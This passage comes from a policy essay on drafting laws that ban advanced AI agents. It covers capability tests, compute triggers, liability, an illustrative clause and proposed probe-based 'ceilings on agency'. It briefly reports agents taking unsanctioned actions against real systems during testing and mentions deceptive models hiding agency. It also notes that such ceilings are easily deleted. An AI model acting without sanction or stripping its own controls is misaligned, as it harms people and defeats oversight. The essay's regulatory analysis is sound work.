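A conversion clause is much clearer if it states how much work counts as easy. It might count a conversion as easy if a competent programmer could do it in eight hours, using software already published and without training the model further. An examiner could then attempt the conversion under those conditions. The eight-hour limit would be arbitrary, and a programmer with a good coding agent can do more in that time each year. If the clause covers everyone who has a copy of a model, one new scaffold could put them all in violation. Limiting it to those who release models would add one more test before release.

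An official test would replace arguments about "most domains" with a score, though the score would have a wide margin of error. The test would need a rule for breadth, such as passing at least half the tasks in at least 15 of 20 fields. An agent that met that mark in all 20 fields would have to fall below it in six of them to become legal.

Someone also has to run the test and act on the result. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. In the United States, the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "independent verification organization" among the bill's defined terms, so the bill's drafters may want outside bodies to do some of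 the checking. The Stop Rogue AI Act, as Common Dreams describes it, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely. These guidelines wouldn't stop anyone, but they would let officials find faults in a test before failing it became punishable by prison.

### Who should have to test?

Officials can count computation more easily than they can measure ability, so a law could require operators to test any agent that runs on a large amount of hardware, and penalize them for skipping the test. American criminal courts would probably not accept a law that instead presumed such an agent was forbidden until its operator showed otherwise. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because the jury might have thought the defendant had to disprove a presumption about intent.

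Suppose the duty starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the rated speed of about ten H100s or 48 RTX 5090s. Almost every household would be far below it. Covering a hobbyist with a single card would mean lowering the limit to 2 × 10¹⁴, and then everyone who ran even a simple agent on such a card would have to take the test. A weather service with the same chips would need no test as long as it ran no agents, but officials would have to check that it ran none.

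Any fixed number or test will go out of date. An agency can update one quickly, but then unelected officials decide what people can go to prison for. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, according to CongressDocket, the Secretary of Energy could replace the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if Congress approved. Congress might take longer to approve a new threshold than developers take to make it obsolete.

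An agency could also list features that don't determine what an agent can do. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 named some rifles and defined others by features such as bayonet mounts and folding stocks. Manufacturers removed the features and sold rifles that fired just as fast. If a law listed particular scaffolds or settings, programmers could likewise replace them in an afternoon.

### Who should be guilty?

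A knowledge requirement protects a hobbyist who has no idea what an agent can do, but it also rewards people for not finding out. Recklessness, the standard in the Sanders-Casar bill, removes that reward. However, almost everyone who builds agents has read that they might be dangerous, and a jury could treat that as awareness of the risk. A compromise is to require knowledge for conviction but make large operators test their agents, so they can't plead ignorance.

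Suppliers are easier to find than hobbyists and better able to run tests. A Chinese court has already had to decide which supplier to hold responsible, when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because the parts they had added drew out the obscene output. The same reasoning would apply to a company that sells finished agents.

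The duties of an open-weight model's publisher are harder to decide. If publishers were liable for everything that anyone later built, few would publish. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require less, namely that the publisher put an advanced system through the government's testing programme before releasing it as open source. The bill's text on Congress.wiki includes such a release in what it means to "deploy" a system.

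Any ban also needs exemptions. Without them, nobody could legally test a forbidden agent or carry out the supervised destruction of superintelligence that the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls for. But even testing can be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues report that, over ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An exemption should therefore depend on how well a laboratory contains its agents, not on its intentions.

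Exemptions for defence are more difficult. A company defending its network may need an agent as good as the attackers' agents, and it can't keep that agent in a sealed laboratory. The law could restrict such an agent to networks whose owners have agreed to its use. A general exemption for the armed forces would be much riskier, since they might have strong reasons to build the most autonomous agents.

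### An illustrative clause

The following text is only an illustration. No legislature has considered it.

> 1. No one may knowingly run a restricted agent without a licence.
> 2. A system of one or more AI models, together with the software that lets them act or divides work among them, is a restricted agent if, as set up, it completes at least half the tasks in at least 15 of the 20 fields of the official test without a person making the important decisions.
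> 3. A person must run the official test before doing any of the following, and again after any material change: (a) releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP; (b) selling or promoting software for unsupervised work across many fields; (c) running agents on hardware with a total rated speed above 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.
> 4. A test under 3(a) must use the best system that a competent programmer can build around the model in eight hours, with published software and no further training. No one may release the model without a licence if that system is a restricted agent.
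> 5. If someone else's change turns a lawful agent into a restricted one, its users have 90 days from official notice to stop running it.
> 6. The department may revise the test and the figures in paragraph 3 once a year. It may license research in sealed facilities, and security work on networks whose owners have agreed.

The computation figures determine only who has to test. Because the ban depends on the score, a small agent can be illegal even if its owner never had to test it.

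### Five cases

The table shows how the illustrative clause and the Sanders-Casar bill, as reporters have described it, would apply to five cases. The first three systems are assumed to have no licence and to score above the limit on the official test.

| Case | Illustrative clause | Who is liable under the clause | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's flagship agent | Forbidden | The laboratory | Forbidden |
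| A hobbyist's loop around an open-weight model | Forbidden | The hobbyist, if aware of what it can do | Probably forbidden |
| A firm's thousand narrow agents, which together do general work | Forbidden if software divides the work | The firm | Unclear |
| The publisher of a general scaffold | Lawful | Nobody | Publishing is probably lawful, but trying it out may not be |
| A lawful system that crosses the line after an update | Forbidden from the update | The supplier, if it skipped the test; users after 90 days' notice | Probably forbidden at once |

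The laboratory has to test its flagship agent because of the hardware it uses. If the result is above the limit, the laboratory knows that the agent is restricted and commits an offence by running it, even inside the company. Today's agents might still stay under the limit. If the official test resembled the Remote Labor Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, the best public agents would score somewhat below half.

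The Sanders-Casar bill would apply before an agent gets that score, because a flagship agent that can hack into computers or automate AI research already has a precursor trait. Roll Call reports that developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, so officials could step in much earlier than under the illustrative clause.

**The hobbyist.** The publisher of the model had to test it with the software available at the time. If the model was under the limit then, the publisher isn't liable for a better scaffold that appears a year later. The hobbyist is liable only if a prosecutor can prove they knew what the agent could do. Messages in which the hobbyist boasts about the agent doing a week of unsupervised expert work might be enough to prove this.

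Officials could make knowledge easier to prove by announcing which models become restricted agents in which scaffolds, but the announcement would also show people how to build those agents. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the agent's skill at office work hardly matters, because the ban on self-modification probably covers the agent anyway.

Suppose a firm has a thousand narrow agents, each handling one kind of task, such as invoices, contracts or code. The illustrative clause treats the whole network as one agent if a coordinating program takes in a client's goal, splits it up and assigns the pieces, but as a collection of tools if managers assign the work and judge the results. Without this distinction, the clause would cover any large company that used enough software. The network would still count as one agent if the firm hired someone to click "approve" on every assignment, because that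 person wouldn't be making the important decisions.

The firm's duty to test depends on the size of its models. A thousand agents, each producing 50 tokens per second with 100 billion active weights, need hardware rated at about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is above the trigger. With models of 4 billion weights, they would need about 10¹⁵, a tenth of the trigger. So a network of small specialists, the kind of AGI that Tomašev and colleagues expect, could avoid the duty to test, and the firm might never learn that it was breaking the law.

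Existing rules have a similar weakness. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found no way, under California's frontier AI law, to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and they found the same gap in the jurisdictions they studied. It is unclear from the published accounts of the Sanders-Casar bill whether many agents count as one system. A prosecutor could argue from *Panzarella* that they do, because they work together.

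The publisher of a general scaffold can't know which model a user will choose. The illustrative clause therefore imposes no duty on the publisher unless it promotes the scaffold for unsupervised work across many fields. A publisher that does so must test the scaffold with the models it recommends, and is liable if it doesn't. Some publishers would avoid this duty by choosing their advertising carefully, but closing that loophole would mean regulating nearly everyone who publishes code that runs a model in a loop.

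The Sanders-Casar bill bans systems that *display* a precursor trait. A scaffold doesn't display one on its own, but its publisher has to run it with a model to test it, and the combination may display one. The publisher could then be guilty of possessing the combination but still be free to distribute the scaffold.

A supplier that changes a hosted model or a scaffold has to repeat the test if the change is material. Obernolte's draft also lists "material modification" among its defined terms. Defining "material" by retraining would miss scaffold updates, which involve no training, so the department would need to look at test results instead. It could require a short automatic test after every update and the full test only if the score rose by, say, five points.

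Users who install an update overnight would have 90 days from official notice to comply, as bump-stock owners did. That is a long time to leave a dangerous agent running, though the supplier of a hosted system could reverse the update within hours. No published account of the Sanders-Casar bill mentions a similar period. A user who ignored warnings about an update could be reckless as soon as the new version started.

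### Ceilings on agency

A law could also limit an agent's behavior rather than its skill at expert work. Boddy and Joseph propose legal ceilings on agency, which they divide into rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence. Developers could not release or continue developing a system that exceeded a ceiling.

Boddy and Joseph's method, which they compare to a volume control, is meant to adjust these traits as well as measure them. While a model runs, each layer produces a list of numbers, *h*. Training a probe on examples of, say, persistent behaviour yields a direction *v* in which those numbers tend to move when the model is persistent. The software then replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets how far the numbers move along *v* and which way. A second probe measures the trait in the adjusted numbers, and the software changes α until that measurement reaches a target between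 −1 and 1.

Ceilings could differ between jobs. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might need high persistence but little independence, while a research assistant might have more independence but flexible preferences. Regulators could require tests under adversarial conditions, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Boddy and Joseph also want absolute ceilings to prevent harm to society as a whole, which they compare to limits on nuclear material.

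This would allow a brilliant chatbot that never acts on its own, which a limit on expert performance might ban. It would also more closely target what supporters of a ban fear, since an expert system that stops to ask for instructions is less likely to escape control. Reading the model's internal activity may reveal agency that a deceptive model hides in its answers.

But a ceiling would be easy to remove from an assembled agent, because it is a small piece of software that runs alongside the weights, and someone who has downloaded the model can delete it. A company that hosts a model could enforce a ceiling on the model itself, but not on the loop a customer builds around it.

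The unit of measurement would also cause disputes. Boddy and Joseph would scale α so that a value of 1 moves the second probe's reading by one standard deviation on a set of calibration examples. If the examples are very similar, one standard deviation is a small change, so whoever chose them would help decide how strict the law was. Until experiments show that the readings mean the same thing in different models, ceilings would work better as a condition for licences than as the basis for a criminal offence.

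### Capability, inputs or both?

The argument for defining the banned AI by capability alone is that its capability makes it dangerous. Such a definition covers an agent however its owner built it, so better algorithms and scaffolds can't get around it. The British bill mostly takes this approach. An individual member introduced it without government backing, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law, so British courts are unlikely to interpret it soon.

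The worst failure of this approach is that people may learn that an agent is prohibited only after they have built it. Even a careful laboratory could build one while trying to find out whether its design was legal. If the agent was as dangerous as supporters of the ban fear, convicting the laboratory afterwards would be of little use.

Limits on inputs alone avoid this problem because an inspector can count chips and operations before a dangerous system exists, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. Governments that distrust each other can also check the count. For new training runs in large data centres, input limits are the easiest of the three to enforce.

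However, this approach can leave the most dangerous agent legal if its models predate the cap and its hardware is too small to monitor. A legislature that kept lowering the limits to prevent this would eventually have to regulate ordinary computers.

A law that used inputs to decide which systems to test, and capability to decide which to forbid, would focus testing on the developers and operators most likely to have a forbidden agent. They could clear themselves by passing the test, which neither a flat cap nor a vague ban allows. Big but harmless systems would stay legal, and a laboratory could test a model at several points during training instead of discovering its abilities at the end. For companies, this is probably the best of the three approaches.

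It fails worst when nobody tests an agent that falls below the trigger. The illustrative clause still makes that agent illegal, but a prosecutor would have to find it and prove what its owner knew. Lowering the trigger would help only if officials could find the people it newly covered, most of whom would be running harmless agents.
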